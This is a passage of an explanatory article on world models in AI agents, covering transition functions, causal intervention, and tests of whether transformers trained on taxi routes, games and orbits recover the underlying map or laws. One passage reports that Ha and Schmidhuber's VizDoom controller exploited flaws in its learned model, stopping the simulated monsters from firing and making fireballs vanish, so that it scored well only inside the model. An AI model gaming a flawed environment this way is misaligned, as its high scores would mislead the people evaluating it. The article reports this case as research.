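# World models in intelligent agents: predicting correctly and understanding correctly

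## What is a world model, and what would make one correct?

A world model is an agent's representation of how its actions move it from one state of the world to another. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a computer program. The representation may be a table, a set of equations or the internal settings of a neural network (a program made of many simple numerical units that adjusts itself to fit examples). It lets the agent work out where an action would lead before taking it. Researchers in psychology, robotics and machine learning have used some version of the idea for decades, and the large AI laboratories have lately returned to it, but they have not settled on a definition. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* lists the open questions: what the model contains and in how much detail, whether an agent learns it or starts out with it, and how to detect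 it.

"Correct" is also ambiguous. A model can forecast events very well and still be wrong about what an action would do, or be wrong in many details and still lead to the right choice every time. Stating this precisely requires a few definitions, which we can give using a very small world.

### A corridor with five positions

For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor with positions numbered 1 to 5 from left to right and a wall at each end. At each step it can move left, stay or move right. The floor is slippery, so a move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent's goal is to reach a charging point at position 5.

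The state is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next. In the corridor that is the agent's position and nothing else. (If the agent had a battery that could run flat on the way, the charge left in it would belong to the state too.) The transition function, which researchers write as P(s' | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s' for each state s and action a. Five states and three actions make fifteen rows, of which these are six:

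| State s | Action a | Next state s' and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 (the wall), probability 1 |
| 3 | left | 2 with probability 0.9; 3 with probability 0.1 |
| 3 | stay | 3, probability 1 |
| 3 | right | 4 with probability 0.9; 3 with probability 0.1 |
| 4 | right | 5 with probability 0.9; 4 with probability 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 5 (the wall), probability 1 |

A world model is an agent's approximation of this table. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) bound the approximation's error by requiring the model's probability for each transition to differ from the true one by at most ε. If an agent's model of the corridor gives every move a 0.85 probability of success instead of 0.9, and is otherwise right, its error is 0.05.

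Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. From position 2, the agent looks up "right" and finds that it probably leads to 3. The same lookup from 3 gives 4, and from 4 gives 5, so the plan is to move right three times. The chance that all three moves succeed at the first attempt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If the agent slips, it can look up its new position and plan again. Control engineers build machines that replan at every step, using a method called model predictive control. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how the controller works out a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from its new state.

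With longer routes and more choices, an agent needs a way to compare plans, and this is what value is for. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy, a policy being the rule by which it chooses its actions. Let each step cost one point until the agent reaches the charger, and let the policy be "always go right". From position 4 the agent pays one point, arrives with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 is back where it began:

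V(4) = −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × V(4), which gives V(4) = −1.11.

The same sum gives −2.22 for position 3 and −3.33 for position 2. An agent at position 3 can now use the table to score its options. Going right is worth −2.22, staying for one step and then going right is worth −3.22, and stepping left first is worth −4.22, so the agent goes right.

An agent could reach the charger just as fast without the table, using only a policy that lists an action for each position: go right at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and stay at 5. The list doesn't include where "right" leads. If someone moves the charger to position 1, the planner searches the same table again and goes left, while the agent with the list keeps walking to the right-hand wall until further training gives it a new list. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward by trial and error, the planner's approach is called model-based and the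 other model-free. The division isn't sharp, because a policy can take the goal as an input along with the position. The list for the corridor then needs twenty-five entries, one for each pair of position and goal, and an agent that has all of them behaves much like one that has the table.

Most agents also cannot observe the state directly. Suppose the corridor is dark and the agent has only a touch sensor that responds to the end walls. It has to infer its position from its history, the record of its observations and actions so far. If it starts at position 4 and goes right, the transition table gives a probability of 0.9 that it is now at 5 and 0.1 that it is still at 4. The agent is at 5 if the sensor then responds and at 4 if it doesn't. Zhu describes this routine, predicting from the model and then correcting with the new observation, as the classical way to estimate a hidden state.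 An agent may therefore need a transition function to know where it is, even before it plans.

### From mental models to learned ones

The idea is older than artificial intelligence. The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that thinking consists of running a model. A person translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into events. An engineer can thus find out whether a planned bridge will bear a train without building it. Another of Craik's examples is Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output matches the height of the water at each moment. Craik held that a model must share its object's "relation-structure", meaning that it has to work in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He added that any model is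 bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it models. He also included an organism's "own possible actions" in what it models, which puts him very close to the definition that Richens and colleagues use.

Histories of the subject usually turn next to Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who wrote in 1948 of "cognitive maps" in rats. His evidence included a 1946 experiment in which he and his colleagues trained rats to find food along one route, then tested them in a "sunburst" maze, whose arms spread out like rays. They concluded that a rat learns to expect food in a particular place, rather than learning a chain of responses to particular stimuli. The evidence for cognitive maps is weaker than its fame suggests. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, criticises textbooks for reporting the sunburst result without the follow-up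 studies, which leads students to take it as settled. Some researchers it cites would abandon the concept of a cognitive map altogether. Scholars also dispute what Tolman meant. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers turned him into a forerunner of cognitive psychology when he was continuing a dispute among behaviourists, the school that explained behaviour by stimulus and response.

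Programmers wrote the world models of early AI programs by hand. SHRDLU, a system from the late 1960s, could answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block, but only about simple shapes on a table. According to Quanta Magazine, handmade models of this kind did not extend to realistic settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned them. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot doesn't need an internal copy of the world if it can look again whenever it needs to know something.

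The alternative was to have the agent learn its model. Richard Sutton's *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991) describes a way to do this that researchers still use. In the corridor example, a Dyna agent corrects its transition table after every step. It also simulates steps using the table and improves its policy based on the results. When it acts, it follows the policy without deliberating first. Dyna plans with its learned models even though Sutton's abstract acknowledges that they will be "ofttimes incorrect".

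*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) applied the approach to neural networks that work from raw images. The agent had three parts. One network compressed each video frame into a short code. A second, the memory network, predicted the next code from the current code, the action taken and a running summary of the past. This network was in effect a transition function, learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. A tiny controller then picked the actions. The agent averaged 906 on a car-racing game that its designers consider solved at an average score of 900. When the controller received only the code for the current frame, without the memory network's summary, the average dropped to 632 and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. What the memory network had learned therefore improved the driving, although the controller never planned a route ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning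 For Economics* (2026) calls this the first paper to make such training work at scale on images, and traces the design to a proposal Schmidhuber made twenty-eight years earlier.

### Two things that go by one name

Researchers use "world model" in two senses. It can mean a representation of the current state, such as a pattern inside a network from which one can read off where the pieces stand on a board. It can also mean a predictor of what actions do. Richens and colleagues distinguish the two and keep the term for the predictor, following the usage in reinforcement learning, because an agent can plan with it. The predictor is roughly like a map and the state representation like the "you are here" dot on it, and a traveller needs both to find a route. Evidence that a system has one is therefore not evidence that it has the other, although people arguing about AI easily confuse them.

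Zhu prefers a broad definition of a world model as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition comes with a useful distinction between passive and action-conditioned predictors. A passive predictor learns only from observations, such as video, and estimates what will happen next, while an action-conditioned one estimates what will happen next given what the agent does. A passive predictor trained on many films of people walking along a corridor to a charger on the right will learn that figures in corridors drift to the right. That is true of those films, but it depends on the walkers as much as on the corridor.

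The question is awkward to ask about language models, the networks behind chatbots, because nobody gives them a transition table to learn. Their basic training is next-token prediction. The network reads a sequence of items called tokens, which may be pieces of words or moves in a game, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Over an enormous number of examples, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that really came next. What the network learns depends on the kind of token it has to predict. In a log of the corridor that reads "2, right, 3, right, 4", the token after "2, right" is a position, and learning to predict it amounts to learning a row of the transition table. The token after "3" is an action, and learning to predict it amounts to imitating whoever was walking. Zhu makes the general point that a single training objective can teach both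 transitions and imitation, depending on which item is missing.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a new and usually smaller dataset. For example, a network trained on logs of many corridors might then train on a few hundred more from a building with a different layout. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into an assistant. Researchers also use it to test what a network learned from its original data, since how the network adapts to a little new data depends on what it learned before.

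A probe is a small, separate model trained to read the state of the world from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes a sequence. To train one, researchers record the activations together with the true state at each moment, such as the agent's position. If the probe succeeds on new sequences, the activations carry information about the state, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and check whether the predictions change accordingly. Even a successful probe for position doesn't show whether the network represents the layout of the agent's environment.

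### Four standards of correctness

People who call a world model correct, or deny that it is, may have any of four standards in mind.

The simplest standard is accurate prediction on familiar data. Researchers hold back part of the data from training and check the model's predictions against it. This test is easy to run and applies to any world model, but it barely tests situations that the data rarely contain. Suppose a log covers 1,000 steps in the corridor, and the agent went left from position 4 only twice. A model whose table is right except for that row, where "left" leads from 4 to 5, gives the correct probabilities on 998 steps. But if the charger is moved to position 1 and the agent starts at position 4, planning with this model fails, because the model contains no route from 4 to any position further left.

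A more demanding standard requires a model to treat two histories as equivalent exactly when they lead to the same state. Two histories lead to the same state when every course of action from then on has the same consequences with the same probabilities. If the floor isn't slippery and the agent starts at position 1, the histories "right", "right, right, left" and "left, right" all lead to position 2, since the first move in "left, right" only bumps the wall. A correct model therefore makes identical predictions after all three. A model that just counts moves to the right and subtracts moves to the left does not. After "left, right" its count is zero, so it fails to distinguish position 2 from position 1, where the agent started. It also treats "left, right" differently from "right", although both lead to position 2. Its predictions are still perfect on logs in which the agent never walks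 into a wall.

Craik stated half of this standard in 1943, when he warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct kinds of thing. The other half, that a model should not represent one state as two, matters for an agent that has to recognise a place it has reached by a new road. Applying this exacting standard requires knowing the true states. Somebody can write them down for a board game or a street map, but nobody has such a list for a kitchen or a hospital.

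### Observing and intervening

The remaining standards concern action. One of them is that the model gives right answers about actions that the agent chooses freely. Accurate prediction does not guarantee this, even when the model is trained well on a large sample.

Consider 200 patients, of whom 100 have a severe form of an illness and 100 a mild form. Doctors give a treatment to 90 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. Among the severe, half of the treated patients recover and 30% of the untreated. Among the mild, 90% of the treated recover and 80% of the untreated. The treatment helps both groups. The hospital's records then come out like this:

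| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated: recovered | 45 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 54 of 100 |
| Untreated: recovered | 3 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 75 of 100 |

The right-hand column alone shows 54% recovery with the treatment and 75% without it. A model trained to predict recovery from whether the patient had the treatment will correctly learn those two figures. If the model is told that the doctors treated a patient, 54% is the best available estimate, because the doctors' decision means the patient was probably severely ill.

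A doctor deciding whether to treat patients has a different question, which is how treatment would change their chances of recovery. If the hospital treated everyone, 50 of the severe patients and 90 of the mild ones would recover, a total of 140, or 70%. If it treated no one, 30 and 80 would recover, a total of 110, or 55%. Treatment therefore raises recovery by 15 percentage points, although the records seem to show it lowering recovery by 21. If the hospital stopped treating people because of the predictor's output, it would have 110 recoveries, compared with 129 under its doctors' existing practice.

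The arithmetic shows where the two questions part. Both average the same recovery rates over severe and mild patients, with different weights. For the treated patients in the records the weights are 90% severe and 10% mild:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54.

For a decision to treat everyone the weights are those of the whole population, half and half:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70.

Statisticians write the first quantity as P(recovery | treated) and the second as P(recovery | do(treat)), where "do" marks an intervention, something set deliberately to see what it causes. More records would not help, because two million patients with the same doctors would give 54% and 75% again, only more precisely. Recording severity would help, because comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group gives the right answer. In the terms of the corridor example, severity is part of the state,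 and the predictor went wrong because its state left out something that affected both the action and the outcome. If the records don't include severity, the hospital can still find the answer by assigning treatment at random for a while, which breaks the link between how ill patients are and whether they are treated.

A model trained on randomly chosen actions can still be wrong about states that those actions seldom reach. Ha and Schmidhuber's model had this problem, although its training data came from random play and so no skilled player's habits could mislead it as the doctors' habits misled the predictor. In a second experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs in VizDoom, a version of the video game Doom, for as long as it could, up to 2,100 time steps. They trained the controller entirely inside the learned model before putting it into the real game. In early trials, the controller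 found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, tricks that don't exist in the real game. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) puts it, an agent in this position "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to the controller seeking out states far from the training data, where the model was wrong, and to its access to the model's internal workings, which made those states easier to find.

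Their remedy was to make the model's predictions more random, using a setting called temperature, so that tricks of this kind would stop working reliably:

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controller that scored almost perfectly inside the model did slightly worse in the real game than acting at random, which scores 210. Its high score inside the model was not due to its ingenuity alone. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it could not learn to dodge. A high score inside a model shows only that a policy suits that model. The best score in the real game came from a controller trained in a model deliberately made harder than the game.

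### Good enough for what?

At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored far above the 750 needed to solve the task, even though the model it had trained in was a poor likeness of Doom and did not track the number of monsters correctly. By the last of the four standards, the model can still be correct enough, because all that matters is whether it leads to good decisions in the matter at hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses this standard in its terminology, judging a model's error by its effect on planning rather than its statistical fit. Zhu likewise holds that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, which is more or less what Craik thought about the tide predictor. Under a formal version of the standard, called value equivalence, a model is correct if it gives the right values for the policies under consideration, whatever else it gets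 wrong.

The weakness of this standard is that whether a model meets it depends on the decision the agent faces. If the corridor agent has a model in which a move succeeds only 70% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, every value it computes is wrong. For example, it calculates that walking from position 3 to the charger loses 2.86 points, when the true loss is 2.22. The error is harmless as long as the only choice is between left, stay and right, because right still comes out best. But if someone installs a trolley at position 3 that takes the agent to the charger for a flat loss of 2.5 points, the agent will take the trolley when it should walk. The same model is no longer good enough, and an agent has no general way of knowing in advance which options it will meet.

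The same is true of the hospital's predictor. Its 54% is the right figure for an administrator who wants to know how many of next month's treated patients will recover, if the same doctors make the same choices. But it is the wrong figure for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. If the hospital acted on it for all 200 patients, 30 fewer would recover than if they were treated.

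## Can a model predict almost every step and still have the wrong map?

Checking a model's predictions is much easier than checking that it treats two histories as equivalent exactly when they lead to the same state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) proves that a model with perfect predictions will also pass the second check, but shows that one with nearly perfect predictions can fail it. The paper then measures how much the two checks differ, using the streets of Manhattan.

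### Perfect and nearly perfect prediction

The proof applies to finite automata, which are worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules for which actions are valid in each state and where they lead. Board games and street maps fit this description. The corridor also fits if walking into a wall counts as an invalid move and the floor is no longer slippery, since an action must always have the same result in a given state.

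Suppose a model reads the actions so far and gives each possible next action a probability. It accepts an action if the probability is above zero, and it accepts a longer continuation if it accepts every step in turn. Let L_W(q) be the set of continuations that are valid from state q, and L_m(s) the set that the model accepts after history s. The model has recovered the automaton if

L_m(s) = L_W(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q.

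Vafa and colleagues prove that accepting exactly the valid next steps after every history is equivalent to accepting exactly the valid continuations, although the second requirement looks far more demanding because continuations can be very long. A continuation is valid when each step is valid given the steps before it, and the model accepts a continuation when it accepts each step given the steps before it. Any mistake about a continuation would therefore have to begin with a mistake about a single next step, which a model that meets the first requirement never makes.

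The result holds only if the model makes no errors after any history. A model that makes very few errors may still be far from recovering the automaton, so the result does not justify the common practice of testing world models by counting how often the predicted next step is valid.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid of seven columns, and they continue until the grid is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A column is a valid choice until it is full, so the state is just the number of disks in each column. Suppose the columns are 1,000 disks high and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn, whatever has happened so far. This model contains no information about the board, but it can only go wrong when at least one column is full. Each column can hold any number of disks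 from 0 to 1,000, which makes 1,001 possibilities, and in 1,000 of them there is room for another disk. The share of states with room in all seven columns is therefore

(1000/1001)^7 ≈ 0.993.

In more than 99% of states, any column the model picks is valid. As the columns get taller, the score would approach 100%.

### Telling states apart and recognising them again

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, explains how a model can predict almost every step and still have the wrong map. It implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other. But even the shortest such continuation may be long. In the corridor, positions 2 and 3 both allow a step left and a step right, so no single step separates them. Two steps left do, because they are valid from 3 but run into the wall from 2. In the Connect-4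 example, the shortest continuation that separates an empty board from a board with one disk is 1,000 moves long.

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. Each test takes two histories, s1 and s2, which lead to states q1 and q2. The true boundary, B_W(q1, q2), is the set of continuations that are valid from q1 and become invalid from q2 only at their last step. The model's boundary, B_m(s1, s2), is the same thing worked out from what the model accepts after each history. Two ratios compare them:

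recall = |B_W(q1, q2) ∩ (L_m(s1) \ L_m(s2))| / |B_W(q1, q2)|

precision = |B_m(s1, s2) ∩ (L_W(q1) \ L_W(q2))| / |B_m(s1, s2)|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, ∩ means "in both sets", and \ means "in the first set but not the second". Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the model accepts after s1 and rejects after s2. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats as separating that truly separate the two states.

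The distinction test measures precision and recall on pairs of different states. The compression test measures only precision, on pairs of histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both histories, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. If the model accepts a continuation after one history but rejects it after the other, its precision for that pair is 0. Otherwise it is 1.

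A model can pass one test and fail the other. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board would score perfectly on the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but it would have zero recall on the distinction test.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker. The state is the current intersection together with the destination, which makes about 21 million states. They built three training sets:

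- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes, computed in the same way after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes that take a random turn at every intersection.

On each set they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. By the usual measures the results were excellent. Given pairs of origins and destinations that they had not seen in training, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the true shortest ones. A probe could also read the current intersection from the models' activations with at least 91% accuracy. The two new tests gave a very different picture:

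| Training data | Valid next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A correct model | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes to the same state, Vafa and colleagues had the model generate 30 continuations after the first route, then checked whether every turn in them still had a probability above 1% after the second. A single disagreement failed the pair. If disagreements were independent and equally likely for all pairs, a score of 0.50 would mean the model was consistent on almost 98% of continuations. The random-walk model scored 100% when the continuations were only one turn long. Its errors, like those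 of the Connect-4 model, appear only over many steps.

To see what map the models' routes implied, Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes from each model and tried to draw a street plan that would make them all possible. Their algorithm kept the intersections in their real locations and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a false street that allowed as many of the following turns as possible. For the random-walk model, the resulting map had many streets that leave an intersection heading northwest but end somewhere to the east, and many of these would need flyovers to cross the streets in between.

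Even if the model had the correct map, a few random errors in its routes might make the map drawn from them look bad. To test this, Vafa and colleagues took routes from the true map and randomly relabelled turns until the routes had errors at the model's rate. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors could not account for the tangle in the model's map.

### Detours and the variety of training data

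A wrong map may not matter to a driver who always gets to the destination. Vafa and colleagues therefore introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random valid turn, always leaving it enough moves to reach the destination. The share of valid routes fell as follows:

| Training data | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
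| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When the detour was always the turn to which the random-walk model assigned the lowest probability, the model still completed 93% of routes at a detour rate of 50%, and 51% at a rate of 75%.

The likely explanation is that a shortest path never contains a wrong turn, so a model trained on shortest paths has hardly any examples of how to recover from one. Random walks wander into dead ends, double back and approach the same corner from every side. The random-walk set was also the largest of the three, but its size probably doesn't explain the model's better results. The noisy-path model was just as big a network and trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion over five passes through its data against 4.7 billion for the random-walk model, yet it had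 the worst compression score and the worst results with random detours. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did far better on both tests than one trained on championship games.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast on small grids. One network learned to predict random walks on four-by-four grids. By its eighth layer it had an internal record of its position that no longer depended on the list of directions so far, and it predicted 98.3% of steps correctly on larger grids. Another network learned to give shortest paths after reading a walk that visited every square once. It did this perfectly, but on a five-by-five grid it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite edge. Further training with random walks improved its results without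 changing its method, which still relied on the directions at every layer. The two networks had different tasks as well as different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

The length of training also made a difference. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new models on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because the models were still improving after one pass. An ordinary transformer then reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of routes at a random detour rate of 75%. A transformer also trained to predict its next internal state from its current one and the next turn reached 0.71 and 95%. Part of what Vafa and colleagues measured was therefore the effect of incomplete training.

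Teoh and colleagues' results also weaken the link between a model's compression score and how well it handles detours. Another of their models, trained to predict several turns ahead with a method called JTP, scored only 0.32 for compression but completed 87% of routes with detours. The ordinary transformer scored 0.65 for compression and completed slightly fewer.

### A wrong map, or a traveller who gets lost?

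A driver with a perfect map will still try to take impossible turns after losing track of where the car is. We can't tell from the routes alone whether the map is wrong or the driver is lost. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk model to find out.

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for it. By matching new activations to the nearest pattern, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time. The model also uses these patterns to choose turns. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with that of another intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from there. This worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test. Streets were harder to find,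 but given the activations and a turn, a set of probes identified the next intersection in 89% of cases.

The model's errors come from how it stores its map. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's capacity and overlap. If the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may take a turn that is valid there but not where the taxi is. Often this causes no error, because intersections with the same exits have similar patterns. The signal becomes especially weak when a taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. This is true of only 0.1% of positions in the training data, but 5.4% of positions on the longer routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps.

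The same weakness explains many of the compression failures. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection. Of these, 94 failed the compression test, yet in all 146 pairs both routes ended with the pattern for the correct intersection. When they moved the destination further away without changing the routes, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. If the model had mistaken one place for two, the remaining distance should not have mattered so much.

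This is a strong reply to the evidence from the tangled map. The control with relabelled turns ruled out random slips, but a model that loses its place makes systematic errors, which the control doesn't imitate. Even so, when Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct position after every turn, the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of the problem remained. The model has most of the map but can't use it reliably, so it still hasn't recovered the automaton by Vafa and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the continuations a model accepts.

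The reply doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy-path model. Both models do represent the direction of the destination, which may be most of what a driver needs on a route without detours.

### Seating puzzles

Researchers can run the compression test on a commercial language model by asking it questions. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models a puzzle in which three people sit in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. To test compression, they gave a model two different sets of clues that allow the same arrangements, and asked after each set whether each of five further statements was possible. A model failed if its answer for any statement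 differed between the two sets.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement completely, but it failed the compression test about four times in five, scoring 0.21. (Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 40% for compression, but their own table gives Qwen 0.53.) A single disagreement across five statements is enough to fail, so the failure rate overstates how often a model contradicts itself. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score would mean that it gave matching answers for about 73% of statements, which is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

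These were 2024 models, and nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026. *RiddleBench* (2025), a set of reasoning puzzles, offers some indirect evidence. The best model it tested, GPT-oss-120B, solved 69% of the puzzles, and all the models struggled with seating arrangements. They often placed the first few people correctly, then broke an early clue when placing a later person. But *RiddleBench* measures whether a model finds the solution, and GPT-4 could solve the small puzzles perfectly while failing the compression test.

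### How much depends on the threshold?

In the theory, a model accepts any step with a probability above zero. Real networks give every step some probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to choose a threshold, and they chose 1%. The scores of the random-walk model depend heavily on it:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
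| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The 0.46 comes from a run with a wider margin of error than the 0.50 reported earlier. At the lowest threshold, the model accepts nearly everything and behaves like the Connect-4 model that ignores the board. No threshold makes the model correct on both tests, as Vafa and colleagues point out, but at 0.01% it comes much closer than the headline score suggests. The models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths do badly at every threshold, with distinction recall never exceeding 0.34.

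In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test that doesn't need one. They look only at the model's most probable next move and search for a valid sequence of moves after which it is illegal. In their chess experiments, an attacker plays White, choosing the legal moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. In ordinary games, their models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Against one of these models, trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, the attacker forced an illegal move in 97% of games.

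A similar model trained on 16 million human games looked much sounder, and the attacker succeeded in fewer than 40% of games. But when Balogh and Jelasity started from positions reached by 60 random moves, the attacker's success rate rose to 86%. They suggest that the model's moves had been leading games back towards familiar positions. Random training data didn't produce a sound model in chess, which complicates the case for using it. Scale may be one reason, since the Manhattan walks contain over 200 tokens for every state, although very unevenly spread, while 10 million games cover only a tiny fraction of possible chess positions.

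Balogh and Jelasity's test works for worlds more complicated than a finite automaton, as long as we can tell which moves are legal. But it only checks whether the model's own moves are valid, so a model that always found one legal move and wrongly ruled out all the others would pass. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such models. For a family of finite automata, a learner that may leave out many valid sequences can avoid producing invalid ones with memory that grows polynomially with the automaton's size. Identifying the automaton exactly takes exponential memory.

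Neither approach helps when nobody can list the valid moves. A planet's position and speed vary continuously, and a prediction of its orbit is more or less accurate rather than legal or illegal. We therefore need a different kind of test to find out whether a model has learned the laws behind the motion.

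## Does predicting motion teach a model the laws of motion?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but nobody could explain why the orbits had that shape until Isaac Newton's laws did so decades later. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) lists other uses of Newton's formulas, such as tracing the path of a cannonball, explaining the tides and sending a spacecraft to the moon.

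Kepler's ellipses and Newton's laws predict where Mars will be next month about equally well. But Newton's laws can also be used to answer new questions, such as how hard the sun pulls on Mars, which the ellipses don't tell us. This suggests testing whether a model that predicts motion has learned the underlying laws by giving it a different problem governed by them.

### A transformer trained on orbits

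In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran this test on a neural network. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the sun's mass. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's.

Vafa and colleagues represented each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, taken either a week or six months apart. They turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next token.

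On systems outside its training data, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. The figure makes the predictions look a little better than they are, because a distant planet barely moves in a week, and a rule that every planet stays where it is would also score above 0.99. But the model's average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that rule's.

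### The inductive bias probe

The model outputs only positions, so Vafa and colleagues couldn't test its knowledge of forces directly. Instead, they gave it small amounts of data about new tasks and studied what it learned. Many rules will always fit a few examples, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to settle on. Given a few measured forces, a physicist would look for a rule based on masses and distances, and a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should do the same.

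Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's activations. They use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state, which for a planet consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

We can illustrate the probe with the corridor, treating a step into a wall as an invalid move. Suppose we randomly label each of the five positions 0 or 1. We fine-tune the model on 100 histories of moves, each with the label of the position it leads to, then have it predict the labels of new histories. A model that learns to predict the labels from the position will give the same answer for "right" and "right, right, left", since both lead from position 1 to position 2. A model that learns to predict them from something else, such as the number of moves, may give different answers.

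The experimenters repeat this with many random labellings and compute two measures. Let φ(x) be the true state after history x, and let m_D(x) be the model's answer after fine-tuning on dataset D. The measures are

respecting state = average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x')] over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x')

distinguishing state = 1 − average of [m_D(x) = m_D(x')] over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x')

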